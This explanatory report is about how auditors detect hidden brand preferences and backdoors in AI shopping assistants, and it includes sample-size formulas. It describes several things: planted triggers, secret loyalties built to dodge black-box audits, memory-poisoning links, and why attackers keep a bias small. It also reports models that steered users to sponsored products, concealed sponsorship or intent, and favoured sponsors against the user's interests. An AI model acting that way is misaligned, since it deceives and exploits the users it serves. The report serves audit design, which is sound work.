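# Hidden commercial leanings and backdoors as targets for AI audits

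## What is a hidden commercial leaning, and how does it differ from a backdoor?

People increasingly ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what to buy. A hidden commercial leaning, or tilt, is an undisclosed shift in that advice. The assistant recommends one company's products more often, or more warmly, than expected from a stated standard of comparison. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately built into an assistant and that appears only after a particular input. Auditors, who test AI systems for faults, have to look for both, and each requires different evidence.

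Suppose an unaltered assistant recommends brand A in 30% of its answers to questions about vacuum cleaners. The tilted assistant, which is otherwise identical, recommends it in 34%. The backdoored assistant recommends it in 30% unless the question contains a particular phrase, in which case it recommends brand A every time.

The tilted assistant's fault can't be seen in any single answer. Of every 34 times it recommends brand A, it would have done so about 30 times without the tilt, and nothing distinguishes the other four. The fault exists only as a difference between the rates of recommendation with and without the tilt. By contrast, anyone who knows the trigger phrase can see the backdoored assistant's fault in one exchange.

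### Basic terms

Assistants of this kind run on large language models. A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions, that determine how it turns input text into output text. Training sets these numbers. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much smaller round of training that adjusts finished weights for a narrower purpose, such as customer service. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, normally with some randomness, and repeats the step. Because of this randomness, an assistant can name brand A today and brand B tomorrow in answer to the same question.

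For that reason, audits measure rates. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) audited the brands that AI search engines show to Italian shoppers, asking every engine each question ten times under each condition. They define a brand's mention rate as the proportion of answers whose text names the brand at least once. An answer that warns against a brand also mentions it, so auditors have to state whether they are counting mentions or recommendations.

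A model's preference can be planted, meaning somebody put it there deliberately, or emergent, meaning it arose from training without anyone intending it. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, study covert patterns in model output that steer what users believe or do, and they allow for both origins. The deliberate routes they name include tampering with training data and covert fine-tuning. Unintended patterns can come from ordinary training that rewards a model for answers people like. Their category of commercial manipulation includes recommending affiliated products, arranging decoy options so that one choice looks better, and slipping product placement into neutral content. In this report, a backdoor is always planted, and its trigger is the input or condition that switches it on.

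The 34% is meaningful only in comparison with the 30%, which comes from a reference model, the model or condition against which the auditor compares the suspect. The cleanest reference is the same model before the suspected change. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the auditor has both the suspect model and the base model it was derived from, but does not know whether there is a bias or what it concerns. Customers of a closed commercial assistant rarely have access to both models, but they can keep the model fixed and vary a condition. Monaco and colleagues compare the same engine with web search on and off. In a separate experiment, they compare the same product page under its real brand name and under an invented one.

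Auditors also differ in how much of the model they can examine. With black-box access, they see only its answers. Grey-box access adds the output probabilities, and white-box access adds the weights and the internal activity, which is the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from covert tampering, describes black-box work as probing for suspicious outputs and white-box work as locating malicious patterns in the weights. Grey-box access matters a good deal for detecting brand preferences. Talaei and colleagues planted a preference for the soft drink Fanta in a small model. Their method relies on the observation that such a model assigns slightly different probabilities from the base model it was made from on every prompt, even prompts unrelated to drinks. An auditor who reads only the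 text can miss these differences.

### Coverage and effect size

We can compare the imagined assistants by coverage and effect size. Coverage is the share of ordinary questions on which the hidden behaviour acts. Effect size is how much the behaviour changes the recommendation rate on those questions, in percentage points.

Coverage depends on the pool of questions being considered. If the pool is all questions about vacuum cleaners, the tilted assistant has a coverage of 100% and an effect size of 4 points. If the phrase appears by chance in one question out of 100,000, the backdoored assistant has a coverage of 0.001%. Its effect size is 70 points, because the phrase raises the rate at which it recommends brand A from 30% to 100%. Multiplying coverage by effect size gives the average shift over the whole pool, which is 4 points for the tilted assistant and 0.0007 points for the backdoored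 one. Over a million questions, the tilted assistant would make about 40,000 extra recommendations of brand A, and the backdoored one would make about seven.

But an average shift of 4 points could mean 4 points on every question, or 40 points on a tenth of them, such as those from people who mention a pet, and none on the rest. Only a breakdown by type of question can distinguish these cases. The narrower the range of affected questions, the more the leaning resembles a backdoor.

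Talaei and colleagues study biases close to that border. They measure a preference rate, which is how often the model favours its target on 50 questions about the relevant topic, and a leakage rate, which is how often the target comes up on 60 open-ended questions about other things. They call a bias stealthy when the preference rate is raised and the leakage rate is not, and they liken it to a hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger. Among all the things people ask an assistant, "soft drinks" does work as a kind of trigger, though the same bias has wide coverage among questions about soft drinks. In practice, a leaning still differs from a backdoor in how often an ordinary user, or an auditor without inside knowledge, meets the condition by accident, since people often ask about vacuum cleaners and hardly anyone types an attacker's passphrase.

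Attackers have a reason to keep a backdoor's coverage low. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a foreign intelligence service that subverts an AI coding tool, and point out that the developer's own tests could reveal a trigger that fires too often. The attackers might therefore choose a single passphrase or require two conditions at once. Either choice lowers coverage without changing effect size.

### Secret loyalties

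Some hidden commercial leanings are secret loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a post that summarises the paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* by Kwon and colleagues, says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and operators, auditors and users do not know of it. That actor, called the principal, can be a corporation. A planted and concealed tilt towards brand A would therefore meet the definition, but an emergent tilt of the same size would not, because nobody intentionally caused it.

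Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place backdoors and loyalties on a spectrum according to how wide a set of circumstances activates the hidden behaviour. At the backdoor end, a fixed trigger produces a fixed output. For comparison, they trained a model of this kind to respond to a set sentence about a sunset with a set declaration of love for a politician. A narrow secret loyalty sits further along the spectrum because it is activated by a kind of situation rather than a string of words. In their experiment, that situation is one where the user shows signs of holding extreme views that would benefit a particular politician if the user acted on them. The model then encourages the user to act. Its wording varies between conversations, but the kind of behaviour is settled in advance.

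The broadest kind of secret loyalty is a general loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the attacker specifies only a goal, and the model works out in each context which actions would serve it. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness and agency for this, but expect that models may acquire both in the near future.

Lamerton and Roger define a narrow loyalty as a measurable increase, relative to the baseline, in the probability of outputs that favour the principal, occurring only when the activation condition is present. Without the requirement for an activation condition, this would be very nearly the definition of a commercial leaning. All of these behaviours are shifts away from a reference, and they differ in where the shift occurs and how large it is.

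| Behaviour | What switches it on | What the model then does | Coverage | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trigger backdoor | A set phrase or marker | Produces a set output | Near zero | Near the maximum |
| Narrow secret loyalty | A certain kind of situation | Acts for the principal in a way settled in advance | Low | Large (their models activated in about 70% of matching test conversations) |
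| General secret loyalty | The model's own assessment of the situation | Whatever would serve the principal | Potentially wide | Varies with the situation |
| Commercial leaning | Any question in the product category | Recommends one company's products somewhat more | High within the category | A few points |

Narrow loyalties sit between the backdoored assistant and the tilted one in coverage, but not in complexity. Kwon and colleagues classify loyalties by how wide a range of circumstances activates them and how wide a range of actions is open to the model. Both ranges widen from a backdoor to a general loyalty. A commercial leaning widens only the range of circumstances, because it applies to every vacuum-cleaner question but does one small thing each time. The model doesn't need to plan, conceal anything or assess risk, so even a weak model can have a commercial leaning.

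Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic ideological bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, as the least worrying form of subversion on their own scale, because standard evaluations catch it fairly easily. A commercial leaning is the closest commercial counterpart to that bias. Their claim presumably holds for slants strong enough to notice, but a move from 30% to 34% may be too small.

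### Where a leaning can sit

An assistant's answer depends on more than its weights, and a leaning can enter at four places.

A hidden commercial leaning can come from the model's weights, as with the Fanta preference that Talaei and colleagues planted, or from the operator's instructions. These instructions are text that the company running the service places before every conversation, and users normally do not see them. Srivastav and colleagues cite reports of mental-health apps whose makers had instructed the underlying model to promote drug sales, without telling users that this was advertising. Commercial steering of this general kind may be easy to remove. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models it covered. The exception, which matters for policy,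 was harmful sponsored products.

Retrieved pages are a third place where a leaning can be found. When an assistant searches the web, the pages it retrieves become part of its input, and companies now rewrite their pages with AI search engines in mind. But a leaning in the weights can determine which pages the assistant reads, because the assistant writes the search queries. Monaco and colleagues inspected the first query that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for each question. The questions were built from search terms that named no brand, and no web results had come back yet, so a brand name in that first query probably came from the weights.

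Finally, there is stored memory, the notes that many assistants keep about a user between conversations. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts, by 31 companies, to write promotional instructions into users' assistants. Typically, the company used a "Summarize with AI" button whose link also contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft notes that the success of these attempts varied between assistants and over time. Most assistants let users view and delete their stored memories.

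Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer writes its instructions, or can read and replace the defaults that came with the software. They can also empty its memory and decide whether it searches the web, though they don't control what companies write on their pages. They have a copy of the weights, which they can inspect and fine-tune, but they had no say in what the original training put there. If the tilt towards brand A persists with blank instructions, no search and no memory, it is in the weights.

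### Difference, quality and intent

An auditor might show, beyond reasonable statistical doubt, that the tilted assistant recommends brand A in 34% of answers while its reference does so in 30%. This would establish that the two behave differently, but not whether product quality explains the difference or whether anyone intended it.

Quality could well explain the extra four points. Brand A may have released a better machine, and the fine-tuning data may have included honest reviews of it, in which case the increase reflects good advice. Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that auditing answers cannot show whether an engine favors a brand for its name or its content. They therefore ran an experiment with invented names, in which fairness meant that brands with equal content ranked equally. This criterion is open to dispute because, as they grant, established brands often have quality control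 and satisfied customers, so a name may carry information about repairs and returns that the product page leaves out.

A model can also favour a brand without differing from the unaltered model. Suppose the unaltered model recommends brand A in 30% of answers, when the merits of the brand's products would warrant 20%. A suspect model that also recommends it in 30% of answers passes the comparison, even though both models favour brand A.

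Intent can't be inferred from the measured rates, because the same four points could result from a secret payment by brand A or from a developer who fine-tuned the model on a retailer's chat logs without noticing that the retailer mostly stocked brand A. A preference can also be both planted and deserved, for example if someone trains an assistant to follow the results of an independent testing laboratory.

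Detecting a behaviour does not always reveal whether anyone intended it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recounts that in July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour but called it unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. The behaviour alone could neither confirm nor refute that explanation.

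With a backdoor, the answer to one of these questions reveals more about the others. If a meaningless phrase raises brand A from 30% to 100%, no fact about vacuum cleaners explains the increase, and it is hard to imagine how such an exact link could arise innocently, though the auditor would still not know who put it there.

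## Why would a planted brand preference be small and frequent?

The tilted assistant in the vacuum-cleaner example favours brand A by a few points on every relevant question. Someone planting a preference might make it small and frequent because it would then earn money from many ordinary buyers and be hard to notice. Experiments on commercial influence support parts of this argument, but most of the shifts they measured were much larger than a few points.

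### The payoff from volume

A company that sells ordinary household goods earns more when more buyers hear its name, and AI assistants give a lot of shopping advice. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of the products that chatbots recommend, cites a 2025 measurement that put product and service recommendations at roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 million shopping answers in categories where brand A competes. A planted preference that raises brand A's share of recommendations by 2 percentage points changes 2 million of those answers. If one in 50 changed recommendations leads to a purchase, and brand A earns $10 on each purchase, the brand gains 40,000 sales and $400,000.

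A backdoor earns far less from the same traffic. If its trigger phrase were as rare as the one in the vacuum-cleaner example, it would add only 700 recommendations, which at the same rates means 14 sales and $140. The planter could spread the phrase, for example through advertisements urging people to paste it into their questions, but then everyone who saw it could reproduce the fault. A rare trigger suits an attacker who needs a specific result on a particular occasion, but a vacuum-cleaner maker needs many ordinary customers.

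The planter would earn more from a 40-point tilt than from a 2-point one, so the case for a small tilt depends on the risk of discovery. Rivals watch how often assistants recommend them and would ask questions if that rate suddenly collapsed. Discovery could also bring legal trouble. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* that US law on deceptive advertising covers rankings that look objective but depend on undisclosed payment. A small tilt is somewhat harder to notice because assistants often recommend different products when someone repeats a question.

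General performance tests would probably not expose it either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that prompting models to serve advertisements while answering users lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%. The models were older, and they inserted advertisements outright, which is a cruder intervention than a slight change in which brand comes first.

The payoff also depends on planting the preference in a popular assistant. If 2% of conversations include one shopping answer each, 100 million shopping answers require 5 billion conversations. A preference planted in a model that a few thousand people have downloaded would earn almost nothing from cheap goods.

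### What buyers notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a chatbot can steer buyers before they notice. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each participant chose a Kindle book from a catalogue to receive afterwards, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

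The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the others, and a participant choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no steering.

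| Interface | Treatment of sponsored books | Participants choosing a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | Placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot | Placed first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot | Actively promoted | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot | Actively promoted, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot | Actively promoted, with an instruction to conceal the intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

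Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the 4.4-point gap between the two placement conditions was not statistically significant. Telling the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference. The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but this reduction was also not statistically significant.

The concealment condition gives the most direct evidence on whether a hidden leaning has to be small. When the researchers told the models to hide what they were doing, the models promoted the sponsored books less forcefully. Detection fell by about half, and the share of participants choosing a sponsored book fell by 20.5 percentage points. A sponsor seems to give up some influence in return for secrecy.

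But the concealed version still produced 18.3 points more sponsored choices than the search page, and fewer than one participant in ten could identify the promoted books. That increase is about nine times the 2-point tilt in the worked example. The comparison is rough, because Salvi and colleagues measured what people chose and the example concerns what an assistant recommends. Still, a planter who feared only the buyers could probably use a tilt well above 2 points, since each participant saw one conversation and had no unsteered one to compare it with. The reason to go lower has to be people who compare many answers, such as rivals, journalists and auditors.

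Complaints from unhappy customers might not expose the preference either. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their book or take a dollar instead. Depending on the condition, 30.3% to 38.7% kept the book, and no difference between conditions was statistically significant. When participants learned about the sponsorship and chose again, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions and 1.2 points in the search condition, but most of those who had kept a book still wanted it.

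Participants chose books priced under $10 in a single session. Someone buying a car or a pension would presumably check the advice more carefully, and the researchers caution that the results may not apply to higher-stakes purchases.

The experiments also suggest that counting brand names can miss a leaning. In the main persuasion condition, the models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they often described the unsponsored books flatly or with caveats. Conversations in which the models hedged more about the alternatives were the most likely to end with a sponsored choice, though this is only an association because the models picked their own tactics in each conversation. An auditor who recorded only which books the chatbot named would see both kinds and could miss that it described the sponsored ones more warmly.

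### Influence among acceptable options

A study of drug advertising found commercial influence that checks on individual answers would miss. "Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence", by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. The researchers ran four controlled experiments across 12 models and 33 clinical scenarios, with 258,559 queries in all, according to HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026). In one task, a model read a description of a patient and recommended one of four named drugs. The researchers compared its choices with and without a labelled advertisement for one of the drugs placed before the case. The advertisement gave information about the drug but did not ask the model to recommend it.

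Models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of answers, compared with 35.0% without the advertisement. Advertising influenced the models when several treatments were reasonable, but it did not clearly change how often they endorsed supplements or chose a drug that was a poor choice for the patient.

A quality check misses this because it doesn't record which acceptable drug the model chose. Suppose three of the four drugs are acceptable for a patient, and a doctor marks each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Without the advertisement, the model divides its answers among those three drugs. The advertisement moves some of the answers from the second and third drugs to the first. Every answer still passes, so the pass rate doesn't change, however many answers move.

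The difference appears only when someone runs the same case with and without the advertisement and compares the rates. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that the researchers urged developers and health systems to run this comparison. Reading the answers was of limited help, since only 29.9% of a subset of written responses acknowledged the advertisement.

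Shopping questions often have several acceptable answers. If four vacuum cleaners are all decent, an assistant can favour one of them without ever giving bad advice. Someone who plants a preference only among acceptable products will escape any check that grades answers one at a time, so auditors need tests that can distinguish favouritism from a judgment of quality.

The shift averaged 12.6 points but varied widely. In four combinations of model and scenario, the model's selection of the advertised drug rose from 0% to 100%. In an earlier version of the study, the shift was 29.8 points for Google's models, 10.9 for OpenAI's and about 2 for Anthropic's, according to Inc. Russia.

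The researchers did not measure whether the changed recommendations affected prescriptions or patients' health. They also showed the models the advertisements directly, so the study does not describe how commercial chatbots' advertising systems work.

### The sponsored flights

A chatbot's operator can also ask for favouritism directly. Wu and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Washington, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The operator's instructions encouraged the model to prioritise flights from sponsoring airlines but did not require it to. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between an unsponsored flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

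Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Rewording the sponsorship instruction twice made no significant difference, so the result does not seem to depend on the exact wording.

One objection is that the models were just following instructions. The company running a booking service is entitled to promote its partners, and a human sales assistant would probably do the same. Wu and colleagues reply that their instruction was a suggestion, so a model that recommended the cheaper flight had not disobeyed. In their view, the rates show how each model weighs the user's interests against the company's by default. But their reply doesn't establish that recommending the more expensive flight is disloyal, because a suggestion from the operator is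 still a reason to act.

In a further test, the researchers told the models to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Many models shifted in the direction requested, as they would if they were following instructions. But obedience does not explain why GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under almost every version, and often did so more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer.

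Another objection is that the cheapest fare isn't always the best one, since travellers pay extra for a shorter journey or a more reliable airline. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so an airline's reputation could not consistently favour the sponsored side. But the sponsored flight was always more expensive, and a model might take a high price as a sign of quality. An auditor therefore can't calculate the size of sponsorship's effect from a rate above 50% alone, and would also need to know how often the same model picks the same expensive flight when neither airline is a sponsor.

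The objection is weakest when the user can't afford the more expensive ticket, because a better flight is then no use to them. When the researchers gave the user only enough money for the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Fact-checking these answers would have uncovered very little, as would grading the drug recommendations.

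### Influence in the prompt and influence in the weights

In all of these experiments, the commercial influence came from text given to the model, either instructions (Salvi and colleagues; Wu and colleagues) or an advertisement (Omar and colleagues). None of the experiments altered a model's weights. The results show what commercial influence can look like in an assistant's answers and how strongly it can affect buyers, but they are not evidence that anyone has planted a preference in a model.

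A user's countermeasures could also work differently against a preference in the weights. In *Just Ask for a Table*, which repeated the flight experiment, the most effective user request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Such a request has to outweigh a single instruction, but a planted preference works without one, and the model might apply it even while doing what the user asked.

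The company that runs an assistant has less reason than others to alter the weights. It can name a sponsor in the instructions and change it whenever it likes, whereas each change to the weights requires more training. Planting a preference makes more sense for someone who doesn't control the instructions. This might be a firm that supplies models for others to run, a contractor who prepares training data, or an employee acting for an outside company. They would probably want a preference that lasts, since they may get only one chance to plant it.

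Providers can also sell advertising openly. Google brought advertisements to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, in May 2025 and had extended them to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and *Just Ask for a Table* cites reports that they reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. Salvi and colleagues note that major companies had earlier described advertising in chat as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

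Open advertising gives a provider a legal way to earn money from shopping questions, which weakens its motive to bias answers secretly. It also gives the provider a commercial interest in what people buy. If a provider promises that advertisements do not affect its answers, an auditor can use the drug study's method to test the promise, asking the same questions with and without the advertisement. But a preference in the weights would affect both sets of answers equally, so the test would not find it. A provider's promise about the advertisements it sells also could not rule out a preference that a supplier had planted without the provider's knowledge.

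### When a planted preference would be large or rare

The volume argument depends on the goods being cheap, because a planter can earn as much from far fewer answers about expensive ones. Suppose that 100,000 of the 100 million shopping answers concern business software on which the seller earns $1,000 per sale. A 20-point tilt on those answers changes 20,000 recommendations. If one in 50 again leads to a purchase, the seller makes 400 sales and earns $400,000, the same amount as from the 2-point tilt on household goods, with one-hundredth as many changed recommendations. An auditor who samples shopping questions at random would draw one about business software only once in every thousand, on average.

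A planter could also target certain buyers. Wu and colleagues included clues to the user's wealth in the flight requests. On average, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. A planted preference might likewise be strongest for the customers who spend the most, whether or not the planter intended that. An auditor who posed only as a shopper on a tight budget would then underestimate the preference.

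A careless planter could produce a blatant preference by accident. To get an effect of only 2 points by fine-tuning a model on text that praises brand A, the planter would have to measure the effect and adjust the training, which takes skill and many test questions. Under the same instruction, the models in the flight study recommended the sponsored option at rates from 28% to 83%, and the effect of the drug advertisements ranged from none to total. Those influences came through the prompt, but it would be surprising if training were much more predictable for an unskilled planter. A blatant preference might still be profitable if nobody exposed it until after one holiday season.

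The strongest reason for auditors to concentrate on small, frequent preferences is that blatant ones are easier to find. Users and competitors will probably report an assistant that recommends brand A every time, so the preferences that stay hidden long enough to need a specialist will tend to be slight or limited to unusual questions. This is a prediction about which planted preferences stay hidden, not about how often people would choose to plant that kind.

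## How many test questions does it take to find each kind?

An auditor needs thousands of answers to find a commercial leaning of a few percentage points, because a difference that small can easily arise by chance in a smaller sample. An auditor who knows a backdoor's trigger can find the backdoor with a handful of answers, but searching without the trigger can take millions of answers or fail altogether.

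### A tilt on every question

The reference model is the unaltered vacuum-cleaner assistant, which recommends brand A in 30% of its answers. The auditor asks it and the suspect model n questions each, then compares how often each recommends brand A. Assume for now that all the questions are different and that the auditor draws them at random, so the answers are independent.

If a model's true rate is p, the rate in a sample of n answers varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variances of the two models add up, so the difference between their sample rates has a variance of

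[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured difference typically lies from the true one.

Auditors conventionally accept a 5% risk of reporting a tilt when the models are in fact the same. To keep to that risk, they report a tilt only if the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. They also want to avoid missing a real tilt. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short half the time. For it to pass the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting the tilt equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of answers needed from each model:

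n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a tilt from 30% to 33%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2211) / 0.03², or about 3,760 answers per model. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this type of calculation.

The cost column below uses a price of half a US cent per answer, the average that *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) assumes for three commercial models.

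| Tilt from a 30% baseline | Answers per model | Cost for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 350 | $3.50 |
| 5 points | 1,370 | $14 |
| 4 points | 2,130 | $21 |
| 3 points | 3,760 | $38 |
| 2 points | 8,390 | $84 |
| 1 point | 33,300 | $333 |

Halving the tilt roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The cost is still trivial for most organisations. Żatuchin expects the practical constraint to be how fast a provider accepts questions and how long it takes to collect the answers.

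With these sample sizes, an audit would still miss one in five real tilts. Catching a 3-point tilt 90% of the time would take about 5,030 answers per model.

An experiment on fine-tuned models gives a rough check on the formula. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and measured whether their behaviour changed on unrelated questions. One set of 30 questions tested whether a model would decline to expand its own resources or role. Each model answered every question twice in each of six wordings, giving 360 answers per model. Llama 3.1 8B declined about 63% of the time. For that rate and 360 answers, the formula gives a smallest detectable change of about 10 percentage points. Kaplan calculated it from the variation in the answers and got 8.3 and 10.8 points in two comparisons. The other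 model, Qwen3.5-9B, declined about 95% of the time when it reasoned before answering. A change of about 3 points was detectable in that case, because rates close to 0% or 100% vary less from sample to sample.

Kaplan also ran a null test, which brand auditors could copy. It compares two samples of answers from the same model, so the true difference is zero. In 40 such comparisons on these questions, the procedure wrongly found a difference twice, as expected with a 5% false-positive rate.

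### A rare trigger

To find a backdoor, the auditor first has to ask a question that contains the trigger. If the trigger occurs in a share q of questions, the chance that none of n random questions contains it is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. The phrase in the vacuum-cleaner example appears in one question out of 100,000, so about 300,000 questions give a 95% chance of including it. A trigger that occurs once in a million questions requires about 3 million, which would cost $15,000 at Żatuchin's price.

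An auditor could trigger the backdoor without noticing, because the unaltered assistant already recommends brand A in 30% of answers. The 3/q rule is enough only if the triggered answer is strange in itself, like the fixed declaration of love for a politician in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. For a subtler backdoor, the auditor could ask each of the 300,000 questions ten times and look for any that produce brand A every time, which would take 3 million answers. An ordinary question with a 30% rate would produce brand A all ten times by chance about six times in a million, but some ordinary questions favour brand A much more strongly, and these would add false alarms.

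Detecting this backdoor by comparing average rates would take about 67 billion answers per model. I calculated this with the formula for tilts, using the backdoor's effect on the average, which is an increase of only 0.0007 points.

An auditor who has asked 300,000 questions without encountering a trigger can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 questions of the kind sampled. But a backdoor could still exist, because an attacker can choose a phrase that no ordinary user would type, and sampling real questions will not find it. Guessing will not find it either, because four words picked at random from a list of 2,000 can form 16 trillion phrases.

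An auditor who knows the phrase needs only a few test runs. If they add it to a question and the model recommends brand A five times in a row, the probability of that at the normal 30% rate is about one in 400, and a few more runs would remove most of the remaining doubt.

### A tilt on some questions

Many hidden leanings could fall between these extremes. Suppose the suspect model recommends brand A 30 percentage points more often to people who mention a pet, and these people ask a tenth of all vacuum-cleaner questions. The average tilt is 3 points, so an auditor who samples questions at random needs about 3,760 answers per model. An auditor who asks only as a pet owner needs about 40 answers per model, because the recommendation rate for these questions rises from 30% to 60%.

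An auditor who doesn't know in advance that pets matter could divide the questions into ten groups, one of them for pet owners, and test each group separately. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so each has to meet a stricter standard, which raises the number of answers needed per group from about 40 to about 67. The whole search takes about 670 answers per model, less than a fifth of the blind sample.

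The saving depends on choosing the right groups. If the auditor divided the questions by price range instead, each group would contain the same mix of pet owners and other people, and the tilt would be about 3 points in each. With 67 answers per group, the auditor would very probably find nothing.

The condition can also be a setting of the model, such as whether it reasons before answering. Kaplan trained a version of Qwen on data in which three-quarters of the medical answers were subtly harmful. With reasoning on, it declined extra resources 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, a difference within the range of chance. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. Nobody has shown that reasoning hides brand preferences in this way, but many assistants let users or operators change how much the model reasons. An auditor who tested only one setting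 could miss a leaning that appears only in the other, however many answers they collected.

### Searching without a suspect brand

The calculations so far assume that the auditor already suspects brand A. An auditor who suspects no particular brand might check 500 at once. If the two models were identical and each check carried a 5% risk of a false alarm, about 25 brands would appear to have a tilt.

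The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% risk by the number of checks. With 500 brands, each gets a risk of 0.01%, and the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.89. For a 3-point tilt, the requirement rises from 3,760 to about 10,700 answers per model, so checking 500 brands instead of one takes less than three times as many answers. The auditor can use the same answers to check every brand in the category, since each answer shows which brands the model recommended. Brands in other categories require separate questions.

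*evalci* offers two corrections that are less strict than Bonferroni's. Holm's method relaxes the standard after each brand that passes, and the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the brands flagged. Both help most when many brands have really shifted. If someone has planted a preference for just one brand, that brand usually still has to meet a standard close to Bonferroni's.

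The number of answers needed also depends on how often the model normally recommends a brand. In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), who work at the commercial firm Unusual, analysed about 37,000 answers from assistants with web search. The answers covered 215 shopping and business questions and a catalogue of 533 brands. In one configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.6, category leaders such as Salesforce appeared in the searches for 77% of relevant questions, and the model recommended them about 40% of the time when they appeared. Multiplying these figures gives a recommendation rate of roughly 31%, close to that of brand A. The same calculation gives about 8% for mid-market brands and 2% for specialists.

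| Type of brand | Approximate baseline | Answers per model to find a 3-point tilt | Answers per model to find a 10% increase in recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category leader | 30% | 3,760 | 3,760 |
| Mid-market brand | 8% | 1,500 | 18,900 |
| Specialist | 2% | 590 | 80,700 |

These numbers apply to a single suspected brand. A 3-point tilt is easier to find when it favors a specialist brand because it more than doubles the brand's recommendations, from 2% to 5%. A tilt meant to bring the specialist only 10% more business would be much harder to find, but whoever planted it would also gain very little from each million answers.

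### Repeats and new prompts

Writing thousands of different questions is tedious, so auditors often ask a smaller number several times each. But repeated answers to the same question are similar. A model might recommend brand A nearly every time it is asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner and almost never when asked for the quietest, so after nine answers to either question, the auditor learns little more from a tenth.

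Statisticians measure this resemblance with the within-prompt correlation, which is 0 if the prompt makes no difference to the recommendation and 1 if it settles the recommendation completely. When the auditor asks each prompt m times, the correlation r multiplies the required number of answers by

1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten repeats of each prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 5.5. Detecting the 3-point tilt then takes about 20,700 answers per model, from 2,070 prompts. An auditor who asked each prompt once would need only 3,760 answers. Repeats reduce the number of prompts needed, but at this correlation they can't reduce it below about 1,880.

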